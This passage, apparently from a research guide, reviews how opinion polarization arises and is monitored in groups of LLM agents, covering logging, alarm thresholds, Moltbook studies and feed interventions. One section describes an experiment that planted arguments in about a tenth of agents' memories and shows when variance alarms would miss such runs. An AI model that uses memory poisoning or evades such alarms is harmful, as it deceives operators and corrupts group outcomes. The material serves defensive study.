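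Most of the splits in the literature come from experiments that build in some of the division. Ohagi used echo chambers to select what agents read, and the group labels showed agents which side they were on. Such experiments can show that a condition keeps camps apart if the same agents behave differently without it. They provide little evidence of how often camps form in groups without such conditions.

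The best candidate for an exception involves much larger groups. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) contrasts two studies. Chuang and colleagues found that agents reached consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, whereas Piao and colleagues found that polarization emerged in networks that thousands of agents had formed themselves. Experiments with a handful of agents and fixed connections could not have detected this. But when agents choose their own connections, similar agents may connect with each other, and a network can look more divided even if no agent has changed its opinion. A control with the same agents and randomly assigned connections would help to separate this sorting from changes in opinion.

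The choice of model also matters. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes an echo-chamber simulation in which GPT-4o-mini agents came to resemble their neighbors, with an index of +0.41. With Qwen3.5-4B in the same simulation, the index was -0.11. Giving the GPT-4o-mini agents a simpler memory also weakened the pattern.

Small groups of current models seem much more likely to preserve a division between two camps than to create one. This doesn't apply to one-sided shifts, which can occur without any special setup because a model's prior can move a whole group toward one end of the scale. When two camps move apart, an operator should check the personas and the model before attributing the split to discussion. In the six-model study, GPT-4.1 agents ended up furthest apart when they could not read each other's messages.

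## Watching a running group and setting an alarm

Baseline runs show how the stances in a group usually move. Once the real group is running, the operator can take the same measurements and compare each round with the same round of the baseline runs. Agents often become more committed as a discussion goes on, so an alarm that compared round 8 with the start would go off in many groups that were behaving normally.

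### What to log

Stances and public messages show that a group's opinions have shifted. To find out why, the operator also needs to know what the agents were reading and remembering.

| What to log | When | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's private stance and public message | Every round | Movement of single agents and of the group |
| The messages that the program put in each agent's prompt | Every round | Agents that mostly read their own side |
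| Each agent's share of the messages written and of the messages read | Every round | A few agents dominating the discussion |
| Memories retrieved into the prompt, with the original author of each | Every retrieval | Old arguments that keep coming back |
| Messages that a person wrote or requested | As they occur | Human influence |
| Versions of the model, the instructions and the scoring method | At every change | Whether the baseline still applies |

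Monitoring should count how many messages each agent writes separately from how often the group reads that agent's messages. Suppose ten agents each write one message per round, and the program shows everyone only the three most popular messages. Each agent writes 10% of the messages, but three agents supply everything the group reads.

An operator can summarize who read whom by tracking, for each agent, the share of messages it read that came from its own camp. With two camps of five, an agent that reads one message from each of the others gets four of its nine messages, or 44%, from its own camp. If that share rises to 80%, the agent is nearly in an echo chamber. The cause may be how the program selects messages, or the other camp may have stopped writing, which a count of each camp's messages would show.

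Memory systems often rewrite what they store. Bu and colleagues tested three that summarize messages, extract facts from them or turn them into linked notes. The text that reaches the prompt can therefore differ from the original message, so the log should contain that text and a link to the original.

### How often to measure

In a discussion of ten or twenty rounds, it is best to measure after every round. Much of the movement can happen in the first round or two, as it did in the paired discussions run by Brockers and colleagues. A single measurement at the end would also miss reversals. El and colleagues saw a few groups build a strong majority and then fall back toward an even split, and saw the majority in others switch sides and later switch back.

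Measuring after every round requires many votes. If 32 agents each vote five times at each of nine readings (one before the discussion and one after each of eight rounds), a single run takes 1,440 votes. An operator who can't collect that many could measure every round at first and every third round later, as long as the baseline runs follow the same schedule.

When agents don't interact in rounds, it is better to measure the group after a set number of messages than at fixed times. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of all posts on Moltbook appeared within the same six hours of the day. Measurements at fixed times would sometimes follow a burst of discussion and sometimes a lull.

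### A rule that predicts the next round

El and colleagues have the largest body of evidence on how agents' opinions change from round to round, with over 10,000 simulated groups, including additional experiments. Conviction rose in all eight combinations of model and question type.

The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and had read nothing before round 0. Asking them again without any messages would have repeated round 0, so the rise in conviction must have come from the messages. But the design may have exaggerated the rise. An agent that voted yes three times out of five wrote its next message as a plain supporter, so its neighbors never learned that it was unsure. The researchers also kept only the questions on which agents' answers varied most between attempts, which left more room for conviction to rise.

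To predict these movements, they fitted a rule borrowed from the physics of magnets. It treats each agent's opinion as either +1 or -1 and gives the probability that the agent's next opinion will be +1:

$$P\bigl(s_i(t+1)=+1\bigr)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}},\qquad h_i=a\sum_{j\in F_i}s_j(t)+b\sum_{j\in U_i}s_j(t)+g_i$$

$F_i$ contains the neighbors that agent $i$ usually agrees with, according to its instructions, and $U_i$ those it usually disagrees with. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each kind of neighbor influences the agent. The last term, $g_i$, is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from its persona and the question.

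If an agent has three friendly neighbors at +1 and one unfriendly neighbor at -1, with $a=0.8$, $b=0.2$ and $g_i=-0.5$, then $h_i=2.4-0.2-0.5=1.7$ and the agent will choose +1 with a probability of 85%. If one friendly neighbor switches to -1, $h_i$ falls to 0.1 and the probability falls to 52%.

If $b$ is negative, agents move away from their opponents. $b$ was positive in six of the eight combinations, so agents moved toward neighbors they had been told they tended to disagree with, and it was almost exactly zero in a seventh. Only GPT-4o-mini agents discussing political statements clearly moved away, with $b=-0.47$ compared with $a=3.00$. This is an exception to Yang's finding that agents don't repel one another, although here the instructions named the opponents.

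### How accurate the rule is

Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so predicting that no agent will change is usually right but useless. El and colleagues therefore scored the rule separately on agents that switched to +1, switched to -1, stayed at +1 and stayed at -1, and averaged the four results. On this average, always predicting "no change" scores 50 for the next round.

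The fitted rule scored between 75 and 86 when predicting one round ahead on questions it had not been fitted to. When it predicted the whole run from the first opinions alone, it scored between 61 and 77. Assuming that every agent keeps its first opinion scored between 53 and 65 on whole runs, which makes it a fairer baseline than 50. The rule beat that baseline by 4 to 13 points.

The rule scored much higher when it used data on which agents read which others. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, it scored 86 one round ahead, while a version that used only the group's average opinion scored 59. This is a good reason to log who reads whom, even in a group that seems to be running well.

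The rule also worked for a mixed group of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scored 80 to 82 one round ahead and 67 to 70 over whole runs. It was much less useful when agents updated at random times, as they would on a live platform. By ordinary accuracy, the best version correctly predicted 80.4% of opinions on political statements over whole runs, compared with 78.3% for assuming no change.

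Even a perfect rule of this kind could not predict how one particular group will end. El and colleagues ran every group four times with the same personas, connections and question, and the four runs often ended in different types of outcome, although only the randomness in the models' answers differed. The example above suggests why, since an agent at 52% could go either way, and the result changes the odds for its neighbors in the next round.

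The rule was better at predicting the mix of outcomes across many groups. The predicted share of each type of outcome was off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for political statements. Because a single simulated run would give very little information, an operator can use such a rule to simulate the rest of a discussion a few hundred times and see how often it ends in a split.

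How agents are connected can sometimes affect the outcome more than chance does. On one question, a group with randomly placed connections stayed on its initial side in all four runs, while the same agents arranged in a grid changed sides in all four. The researchers describe this result as uncommon.

### What the three regimes mean

El and colleagues set their cut-offs to give indifference, polarization and consensus about equal shares, so readers can learn little from the labels about how common polarization is. For Gemma agents on mathematics problems, a group counted as polarized if its conviction was at least 0.94 and its net opinion was within ±0.994. If 31 of the 32 agents voted the same way every time and the last agent cast one dissenting vote out of five, the net opinion would be 0.9875, and the group would count as polarized even though almost anyone would call it unanimous.

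For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the corresponding limit was ±0.375, which is the net opinion of a committed group divided 22 to 10. The same label therefore describes very different groups depending on the model. An operator should choose cut-offs based on what would be harmful in the task and use the same ones for every model.

### Signals that may come before a split

None of these experiments tested an early warning, so it is unclear whether any signal reliably appears before a group splits. The most promising candidate is rising conviction while net opinion stays near zero. An invented group might look like this:

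| Round | Net opinion | Conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.02 | 0.22 |
| 1 | -0.04 | 0.35 |
| 2 | +0.03 | 0.52 |
| 3 | +0.01 | 0.70 |

By round 2, agents on both sides are becoming firmer, although the average has hardly moved. (The starting value of 0.22 is about what random votes would produce.)

This signal would produce false warnings, because groups on their way to consensus may look similar for a round or two. Under El and colleagues' fitted rule, neighbors who agree make each other less likely to switch, so an undecided group tends to become committed, but its members can settle on one side or split between two. When the researchers added randomness to the rule, they found that to remain undecided, groups would have needed more randomness than they had.

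Three other signals could help to tell the two paths apart:

- Agents read more and more of their own side. A group heading for consensus loses its opposing camp, while in a group heading for a split both camps survive and hear less from each other.
- Fewer agents change sides. This is worrying only if there are two camps, because agents that never switched were the most common type in most of El and colleagues' settings.
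- Each camp keeps retrieving the same few memories.

Some drift comes from how the answers are labeled rather than from the subject. On mathematics problems with the correct answers balanced between two labels, Llama-3.1-8B shifted toward one label regardless of which answer it stood for, and the share choosing the other label fell from 39% to 16%. Swapping the labels in half the votes would keep this drift from setting off an alarm.

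### Balanced feeds can hide a problem

It might seem sufficient to check that every agent reads a fair mix of views. Bu and colleagues showed that it isn't. They simulated discussions among 30 to 50 agents over five rounds, using eight topics, two models and three memory systems, and repeated each condition 20 times. Every agent's feed contained roughly equal numbers of posts for each position. When about 10% of the agents had planted arguments in their memories, the mean variance of the group's opinions rose from 0.098 to 0.146. (These figures average over several possible positions on each topic, so they are not comparable with the variance of a single stance.)

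Most of the increase came from the other 90% of agents, so an operator who looked only at the affected agents would have missed most of it. The mix of posts alone would have shown nothing unusual. An operator could log retrieved memories to see whether the same argument keeps turning up, and log which agents read whose posts to trace where it spreads next.

### Setting the threshold

A simple alarm goes off when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. If the baseline runs have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$ in a given round, a reading of $x$ is

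$$z=\frac{x-m}{s}$$

standard deviations above normal, and the alarm goes off when $z$ is greater than 3.

Bu and colleagues' results show how much depends on $s$. The table covers one of their discussions, about what an agent means when it says it "wants" something. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-Flash with either LangMem or Mem0 as their memory system. The ± figures are assumed to be standard deviations between runs, as they are elsewhere in the study.

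| | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline variance | 0.082 ± 0.005 | 0.126 ± 0.021 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.097 | 0.189 |
| Variance with planted arguments | 0.130 ± 0.009 | 0.191 ± 0.007 |
| Rise, in baseline standard deviations | 9.6 | 3.1 |

The variance rose more with Mem0 (by 0.065) than with LangMem (by 0.048), but the rise was much harder to detect with Mem0 because its ordinary runs differed more from one another. With LangMem, practically every affected run would have set off the alarm. With Mem0, the average affected run was barely over the threshold, and if the affected runs followed a bell curve, about 39% of them would have gone unnoticed.

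Each configuration also needs its own threshold. An operator who measured the baseline with LangMem and then switched to Mem0 without updating the threshold would get an alarm in about 92% of normal runs.

#### False alarms

If normal readings follow a bell curve, 0.135% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so a thousand checks would produce 1.35 false alarms on average. If the alarm also covers unusually low readings, the average doubles to 2.7. The low side is worth including because a sudden drop in variance may mean that the agents are agreeing too readily.

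An operator who checks a group every hour will make a thousand checks in only six weeks, and should expect four times as many false alarms when watching four measures instead of one. Successive readings from one group resemble each other, so false alarms will tend to cluster, but their average number stays the same.

The figure of 1.35 also assumes that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. In practice both come from a limited number of baseline runs, and a small sample can easily make the normal range look too narrow. Allowing for this gives the following averages:

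| Baseline runs | False alarms per 1,000 checks, high side only |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| Exact values known | 1.35 |

Using five runs per condition, which is common in this field, would produce almost twenty times as many false alarms as expected from the textbook figure. Increasing the number of runs from five to twenty removes most of the excess.

Variance doesn't always follow a bell curve, because it can't fall below zero. In another of Bu and colleagues' discussions, the baseline was 0.054 ± 0.046, which puts the lower threshold at -0.084, so an alarm for unusually low variance could never go off. The operator could instead rank the reading against the baseline runs, without assuming any particular curve. With 20 baseline runs, however, a normal reading will be higher than all of them one time in 21, or about 48 times in 1,000 checks. Reducing this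 to one in 1,000 would take 999 baseline runs.

Variance alone would also miss a group whose members all shift in the same direction, so net opinion and extremity need their own thresholds. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how often such groups actually develop these problems, which matters when deciding whether to intervene.

### What researchers have seen on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. It is the best-studied case of agents interacting outside a laboratory. The studies described here show how attention and influence worked there, but they can't show whether Moltbook polarized because they didn't measure agents' stances on a fixed question over time.

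Price and colleagues collected about 20,000 posts and 192,000 comments from the first twelve days. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything. It was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received, which means that very few of the many accounts that wrote posts attracted upvotes.

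Replies were spread more widely than votes. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped the replies among 17,417 accounts on February 2 and found that the top 10% of accounts received nearly half of them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ranked accounts each day by how much attention they drew from other prominent accounts, and different accounts ranked highest on different days. A few accounts may therefore receive much of the attention on one day without forming a permanent elite, so an operator should calculate shares over several periods.

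Conversations were short and mostly went one way. In Price and colleagues' data, when one account commented on another's post, the other returned the interaction only about 1% of the time. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that 93.8% of comments in a larger, fourteen-day dataset replied directly to a post instead of continuing a thread.

What agents read also seemed to have little effect on what they wrote. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later ones were no more similar to that post than expected by chance. Agents didn't write more like their own popular posts after receiving votes, either. But the researchers measured similarity with embeddings, which mainly reflect subject and wording. If an agent switched from supporting a proposal to opposing it in much the same words, this measure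 might show little change.

**Sentiment.** *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analyzed 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from January 27 to May 6. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones but did not lead to escalating negativity. Of the replies to negative content, 53% were neutral, 30% negative and 17% positive.

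Some negativity does seem to carry over into replies, since only about 20% of replies to negative content were negative when the researchers shuffled the replies at random, a lower share than in the original data. They found little sign that negativity spread from one day to the next. The tone of posts correlated about as strongly with the tone of comments on the next day (0.54) as on the same day (0.55), and delayed spreading should have made the next-day correlation higher.

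Tone is a poor substitute for stance, since a calm reply may endorse an extreme claim. The classifier's labels also differed from the hand-checked labels on 16% of 300 test texts. An operator could use sentiment as a quick first check on a large platform, but a polarization alarm should be based on stances.

**Hidden human influence.** A person may have told an agent what to post. Li looked for signs of this in the timing of posts. Many Moltbook agents run on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their mean, and treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

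A 44-hour outage (approximately) on Moltbook provided a test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 88% had irregular timing, a much higher share than in the data as a whole. This fits the idea that irregular accounts have owners who pay close attention to them. But the outage could also make a regular agent look irregular. Ten intervals of four hours and one of 44 give a value of about 1.5, well into the "human-influenced" range, unless the calculation leaves out the gap. The exact percentages deserve little confidence for this reason, and because irregular timing was unrelated to promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the text.

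Other evidence suggests that humans were substantially involved. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed to have. An unsecured database also let people post as any agent. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, which included claims of consciousness and an invented religion, began with a clearly autonomous account. At one stage, four accounts posted 32% of all comments.

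One person who runs a hundred agents can make a camp look large even if it represents only that person's opinion. An operator who opens a group to outside agents should therefore record who owns each one and calculate the measures per owner as well as per agent.

### What outside observers cannot see

Price and colleagues list several gaps in the public data. Moltbook showed how many votes a post received but not who cast them. Their method of collecting comments returned at most 100 per post and left out replies to other comments, so the busiest discussions were the least complete. Accounts that only read did not appear in the data.

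This last gap is the most serious for anyone studying polarization. Public data include the posts an agent answered, but not those it read and ignored. An outsider who sees agents replying mostly to their own side can't tell whether the platform showed them only that side's posts or they saw everything and chose what to answer, and these two problems have different remedies.

Outside observers also can't see the agents' private stances or retrieved memories, so to them the kind of change that Bu and colleagues produced would look like agents diverging on their own. Even Moltbook's operator may lack some of this information, because the agents connect from other people's systems, with instructions that their owners write and can change without telling anyone.

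## Widening what agents read and whom they hear

If the log shows that agents mostly read their own side, the obvious response is to widen their inputs. An operator can do this in four ways:

- Show agents messages from the opposing camp, whose arguments may pull them back.
- Supply viewpoints that nobody in the group holds, so that the arguments are less one-sided.
- Connect agents that did not hear each other before, so that influence can travel between camps.
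- Run the agents on several models, so that they do not all share one model's leanings.

Each works through a different mechanism, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

### Opposing messages

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network of 500 GPT-4o-mini agents, with personas based on respondents to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent could write a post about the news, repost something or follow another account. Its feed had ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it did not follow.

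The researchers measured political segregation with the E-I index:

$$EI=\frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

Here $E$ is the number of links between political groups and $I$ is the number within them. The index averaged -0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of links crossed political lines. The researchers then tested six changes, with five runs of each.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed account | Other effects |
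|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show the newest posts first | 56 | Strongly partisan users had more of an advantage in attracting attention |
| Favor posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable change in segregation or the partisan advantage |
| Favor posts from political opponents | 188 | Little change on any measure |
| Favor posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | More links between political groups and a smaller partisan advantage, but attention slightly more concentrated overall |
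| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Hide profiles | 192 | Attention slightly more concentrated overall |

Favoring posts from opponents had almost no effect, because agents kept engaging with their own side. Three of the other changes made something worse. Showing the newest posts first spread attention far more evenly (the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51), but it strengthened the association between partisanship and influence. Favoring empathetic posts raised the share of links between political groups from about 8% to 13%, though this improvement is uncertain because one of the five unchanged runs had the same index, -0.74. Favoring these posts also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring ones. Hiding profiles concentrated attention slightly too, with no clear benefit.

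Larooij and Törnberg consider these effects upper bounds because they made each change stronger than a real platform plausibly would. But the feed changes affected only five of the ten posts, so a stronger test is possible. They also measured links and attention rather than stances, so a change that had no effect on these measures could still have moderated the agents' opinions.

Position in the feed may matter more than quantity. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways of promoting verified news to 13,835 agents. Moving the news to a prominent position increased engagement more than adding more news or attaching a celebrity's name. This study didn't measure changes in opinion either.

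#### Do opposing views backfire?

The best-known warning about widening exposure comes from a study of people. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter often. They paid a random selection to follow an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from the other side. After a month, the Republicans in this group were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than they would otherwise have been. For the 53 who answered every question about the messages correctly, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change could easily have been due to chance.

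On the scale from -1 to +1, these Republican shifts are 0.04 and 0.20. The researchers could not identify the cause. The messages came from politicians and other prominent figures, so some participants may have reacted more to elites than to opposing arguments.

Backfire is possible in people but far from inevitable, as other experiments show. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including ideological extremity, among 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a two-month experiment in which news from the opposing side reduced hostility between political groups.

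Whether repulsion carries over to agents seems to depend on the model and the set-up. Yang found no repulsion in five recent models, while El and colleagues found it in GPT-4o-mini agents discussing politics. *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that contact with opponents sometimes made GPT-3.5 agents more extreme.

Small models may have the opposite problem and give in too easily. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) asked seven agents with different values, running on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to rank three policy options. When the agents read summaries of one another's critiques, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticized, typically one that none of them had supported at first. Limiting each agent to critiques from agents with conflicting values didn't solve this, since even one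 relevant counterargument could make an agent abandon its position.

Before changing the feed, an operator can test whether opposing messages make an agent backfire or agree too easily. The operator can show one agent an opposing message many times, always from the same starting prompt, and do the same with an unrelated message of equal length. If the agent moves further from the opponent's position after the opposing message than after the unrelated one, there is a risk of backfire. If the agent switches sides regardless of the argument's quality, wider exposure will probably produce agreement that means little.

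#### When avoiding conflict makes things worse

An operator might instead keep the camps apart to calm the discussion. Coscia and Rossi (2022), in *How minimizing conflicts could lead to polarization on social media*, used a mathematical model to show how this could backfire. Each simulated user has a position $p$ between -1 and +1 and a tolerance $\phi$. Friends within that distance attract the user, and friends beyond it repel the user. Leaving out the similar effect of news, a user $u$ with $n$ friends moves by

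$$\Delta p_u=\frac{\sigma}{n}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{near}}(p_v-p_u)+\sum_{\text{far}}(p_u-p_v)\Bigr]$$

where $p_v$ is a friend's position and $\sigma$ controls how easily users change their minds. Take a user at +0.2 with friends at +0.25 and -0.2, and let $\sigma$ be 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the second friend repels the user, who moves out to about +0.31. With a tolerance of 0.5, both friends attract the user, who moves in to about +0.11.

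Users also drop friends and news sources whose positions are too far from their own, and sources move toward their audience's average position if this would reduce complaints. In simulations of 942 users and 800 sources, a tolerance of 0.1 produced clusters at both extremes and one in the middle. Higher tolerance brought most users toward the middle. When tolerance was low, more sharing made the extreme clusters larger because users saw more content that repelled them.

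This model assumes repulsion, so it provides no evidence that agents repel each other. If they don't, more sharing should not push them outward. But dropping contacts with distant opinions could still preserve a division, as it does in the bounded-confidence model, which has no repulsion. Removing hostile wording from an opponent's messages while keeping the argument seems safer than blocking the opponent.

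### Viewpoints that nobody in the group holds

A group of like-minded agents may have no one to argue the other side. Persuasive arguments theory suggests that such groups become more extreme because their members hear mostly reasons for one side, so giving them reasons for the other side could help even if no member believes those reasons.

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested this with people, not agents, at Delft University of Technology. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, discussed compulsory energy improvements for homes and the expansion of offshore wind power. Every student took part in two sessions. In one, an AI system built on DeepSeek-V4 supplied missing viewpoints. In the other, it summarized the discussion, looked for common ground and suggested a compromise. Each session had five rounds of two and a half minutes, and the AI sent a message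 after each round.

To find missing viewpoints, the researchers first grouped the answers of more than 12,000 people in a Dutch climate survey into personas. After each round, the system:

1. chose a persona whose views were absent from the discussion;
2. looked for points on which that persona would disagree;
3. retrieved evidence from a prepared set of documents;
4. showed the group a description of the persona and posted a counterargument.

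It also kept a record of what it had raised, to avoid repeating itself.

Fewer students moved toward their group's initial leaning when the system supplied missing viewpoints. More kept their original position, but the number who moved the other way did not differ significantly. Most of the four groups became more moderate on average. With the common-ground system, two of the four became more extreme, most clearly one in which three of the four members initially opposed the policy.

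The students also rated the missing-viewpoint system higher for balancing the arguments (5.17 against 3.98) and for reducing pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86). The difference was larger for balance, which fits the idea that new arguments mattered more than the presence of another persona.

Four groups are far too few to establish an effect, and the researchers call their findings descriptive. They formed the groups at random, so the study did not test groups chosen to be like-minded. No session ran without AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose because introducing missing viewpoints reduced polarization and how much because searching for common ground increased it.

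Fulay and Roy tried a similar tool in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. It transcribed the conversation, invented three absent stakeholders and listed what each might object to. Students strongly agreed that this sparked discussion of missing perspectives (average rating 6.16, apparently out of 7). Two groups then proposed asking an expert panel about small businesses, a concern that several of the invented stakeholders had raised.

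The students' rating of their own ability to hear and respect opposing arguments rose from 5.37 to 6.00, but they had taken part in other discussions that day, and there was no comparison group. Some students found the generated questions too general. One warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices if it became a poor substitute for including them, and suggested presenting missing points instead of fully developed characters.

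That suggestion may suit agents too, because a list of arguments can't look like another vote for one side the way a new persona can. Neither study tested agents. If one model writes both the discussion and the missing viewpoint, it may also argue poorly for a side it leans against. In the climate debates described earlier, even agents assigned to argue for natural causes started out near neutral. Taking arguments from documents or survey answers, as Xia and colleagues did, should reduce this problem.

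### New links between agents

If agents average what they hear, new links determine how quickly two camps converge. In this case, Yang's formula multiplies the gap between two equal camps by $1-2q$ each round, where $q$ is again the share of an agent's connections that lead to the other camp. The gap takes about seven rounds to halve when $q=0.05$, but only one when $q=0.25$.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that agents' disagreement shrank in roughly this way, at a speed closely related to the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, which is $1-2q$ in this example. But the opinion the agents settled on depended mainly on the topic and the model's biases, and hardly on their starting opinions. New links may therefore just bring a group sooner to the position the model is biased toward.

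Widening what agents read and whom they hear did little once a group had already split. In the main intervention experiment by Piao and colleagues, 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussed which US party they supported and could choose new contacts or drop old ones. The agents started out mostly moderate but had polarized by step 35. The researchers then made one of five changes, kept it in place until step 40 and compared the result with an unchanged group. They measured polarization as extremity, on a scale from 0 to 2.

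| Change after the group had polarized | Reduction in extremity |
|---|---|
| Tell agents to be open to persuasion by diverse opinions | 11.8% |
| Send every agent neutral messages from influential accounts | 8.8% |
| Assign contacts at random | Less than 8.8% |
| Let agents hear only moderate opponents | Less than 8.8% |
| Tell agents to seek out people with diverse opinions | Less than 8.8%, with limited effect |

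The last change failed because the network had almost stopped changing, so agents that were willing to meet opponents rarely did. Hearing only moderate opponents reduced extremity less than either of the first two changes, even though it should have removed all like-minded contact.

The most effective change altered how the agents responded to what they read, rather than widening what they read. It resembles raising the tolerance in Coscia and Rossi's model. But its 11.8% reduction in extremity is modest, since a group at 1.50 would still be at about 1.32. The researchers followed the agents for only five steps, and on one issue, so the changes might have had larger effects over a longer period.

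Rewiring from the beginning had a much larger effect. When Piao and colleagues replaced the agents' self-made network with a random or fixed one, a single camp came to dominate, similar to the one-sided shift Ohagi saw after weakening the echo chamber. This is not necessarily an improvement, but an operator who measured only whether the second camp disappeared would count it as a success.

The effect of new links also varies by model. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* describes a test in which 30% of the agents held a favorable opinion. With maximum contact between the groups, favorable opinions became the most common among Llama agents, although the agents never reached consensus. Gemma agents barely changed at any level of contact. If agents can choose whom to hear, some will undo the operator's work, since Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agents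 strongly preferred like-minded peers.

### Groups built from several models

Agents that run on the same model share its training, so giving them different personas may not make them independent. Running them on different models may bring in different leanings, and the resulting disagreements could keep the group from settling too easily on one answer. Mixing models won't help if they all lean the same way.

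Sela provides the best test on questions of value. Three agents first debated policy options on child welfare or housing. Seven others, the evaluators, then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's answers. Each topic had 25 runs in which every agent used Mistral-7B and 35 in which each evaluator used a different model.

Sela measured how far the evaluators agreed on a first choice. If the most popular option gets $v$ of the seven votes, the reported values correspond to

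$$\frac{v-7/3}{7-7/3}$$

which is 100% for a unanimous vote and 14% for a split of three, two and two. Mixing models reduced this concentration from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. In votes, the most popular option fell from about 5.6 to 4.5 on the first topic and from 4.5 to 3.4 on the second.

On child welfare, the same option still won 32 of the 35 mixed runs. The outcome changed more on housing, where Mistral groups had chosen public housing in 23 of 25 runs, but mixed groups chose rent control in 15, public housing in 12 and deregulation in three, and tied in five.

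Some of this variety may come from agents not keeping to their roles. Of three evaluators given the same instruction to prioritize security, the one on Gemma2-9B reasoned consistently from that value, while the one on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted toward arguments about performance. A stronger model judged how well each evaluator's reasoning fitted its assigned values. By that standard, only about half of the comparisons between conflicting values were trustworthy. Mistral-7B was also the only single-model baseline, and another model might have produced more varied votes by itself.

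Giving more weight to evaluators that reasoned faithfully lowered concentration to 40.8% on child welfare but raised it to 26.6% on housing, because the most faithful evaluators on housing tended to favor the same option. An operator who uses such weights should therefore also report the unweighted votes.

The results are less encouraging for questions with a correct answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten agents, five on each of two models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than the better of its two models alone. On difficult arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen and Llama agents got 33.7% right, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone. But Llama and Ministral agents together got 62.0% right on the same problems, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. Agents in mixed teams gave in to their peers about as often as those in single-model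 teams.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found that most mixed groups scored between the worst and best single-model groups. By contrast, *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) found that mixing models was the main source of improvement in its debates, while different personas added little. Its larger models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the benefit may depend on every member being capable enough to contribute.

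Mixing models also doesn't stop discussion from narrowing a group's ideas. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared mixed groups that debated with mixed groups that only voted. Debate lowered the diversity score from 3.41 to 3.29 in one test and from 2.89 to 2.63 in the other. A modified debate raised the scores to 3.91 and 3.08, with similar quality. Among other changes, it gave agents different ways of approaching the task.

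There is very little evidence on how opinions in mixed groups change over a long discussion. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, five agents, each running a different model, discussed an invented person for 20 rounds. They reached consensus more slowly than single-model groups, and some agents influenced the discussion much more than others. But each model had one fixed starting stance, so an agent's influence could have come from its model or its stance. The estimates of influence also changed with the set-up. DeepSeek V3 appeared to give Qwen2.5 76% of its attention in one version and none in the version that reminded agents of their first opinions.

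The case for mixing models to prevent polarization is therefore weak. Mixing models is a reasonable way to collect different judgments on a question of value, especially if the agents answer separately, but it is much less certain to help once they start to influence one another.

### Changing inputs early or late

None of these studies tested the same change on otherwise identical groups, both before and after camps formed. Piao and colleagues come closest. Neutral influencers reduced extremity by 8.8% when they joined the polarized group of 1,000 agents, and by 28.2% in a separate test with 100 agents, where they started earlier. The earlier start probably helped, but the smaller group may also have been easier to influence, and the influencers seem to have had longer to work.

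Before the agents exchange messages, the operator should choose the models, collect each agent's private answer and check for a shared leaning. If the leaning is strong, connecting all the agents immediately could make a varied group one-sided. It may be better to let small subgroups finish their own assessments first, provided each starts with a mix of views. With small models, agents should vote before they read one another's critiques.

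Arguments missing from a discussion should be added in the first round or two, when opinions often move most. Each should come with evidence and appear prominently in the prompt. An argument added after a like-minded group has agreed would have to outweigh several rounds of messages for the other side.

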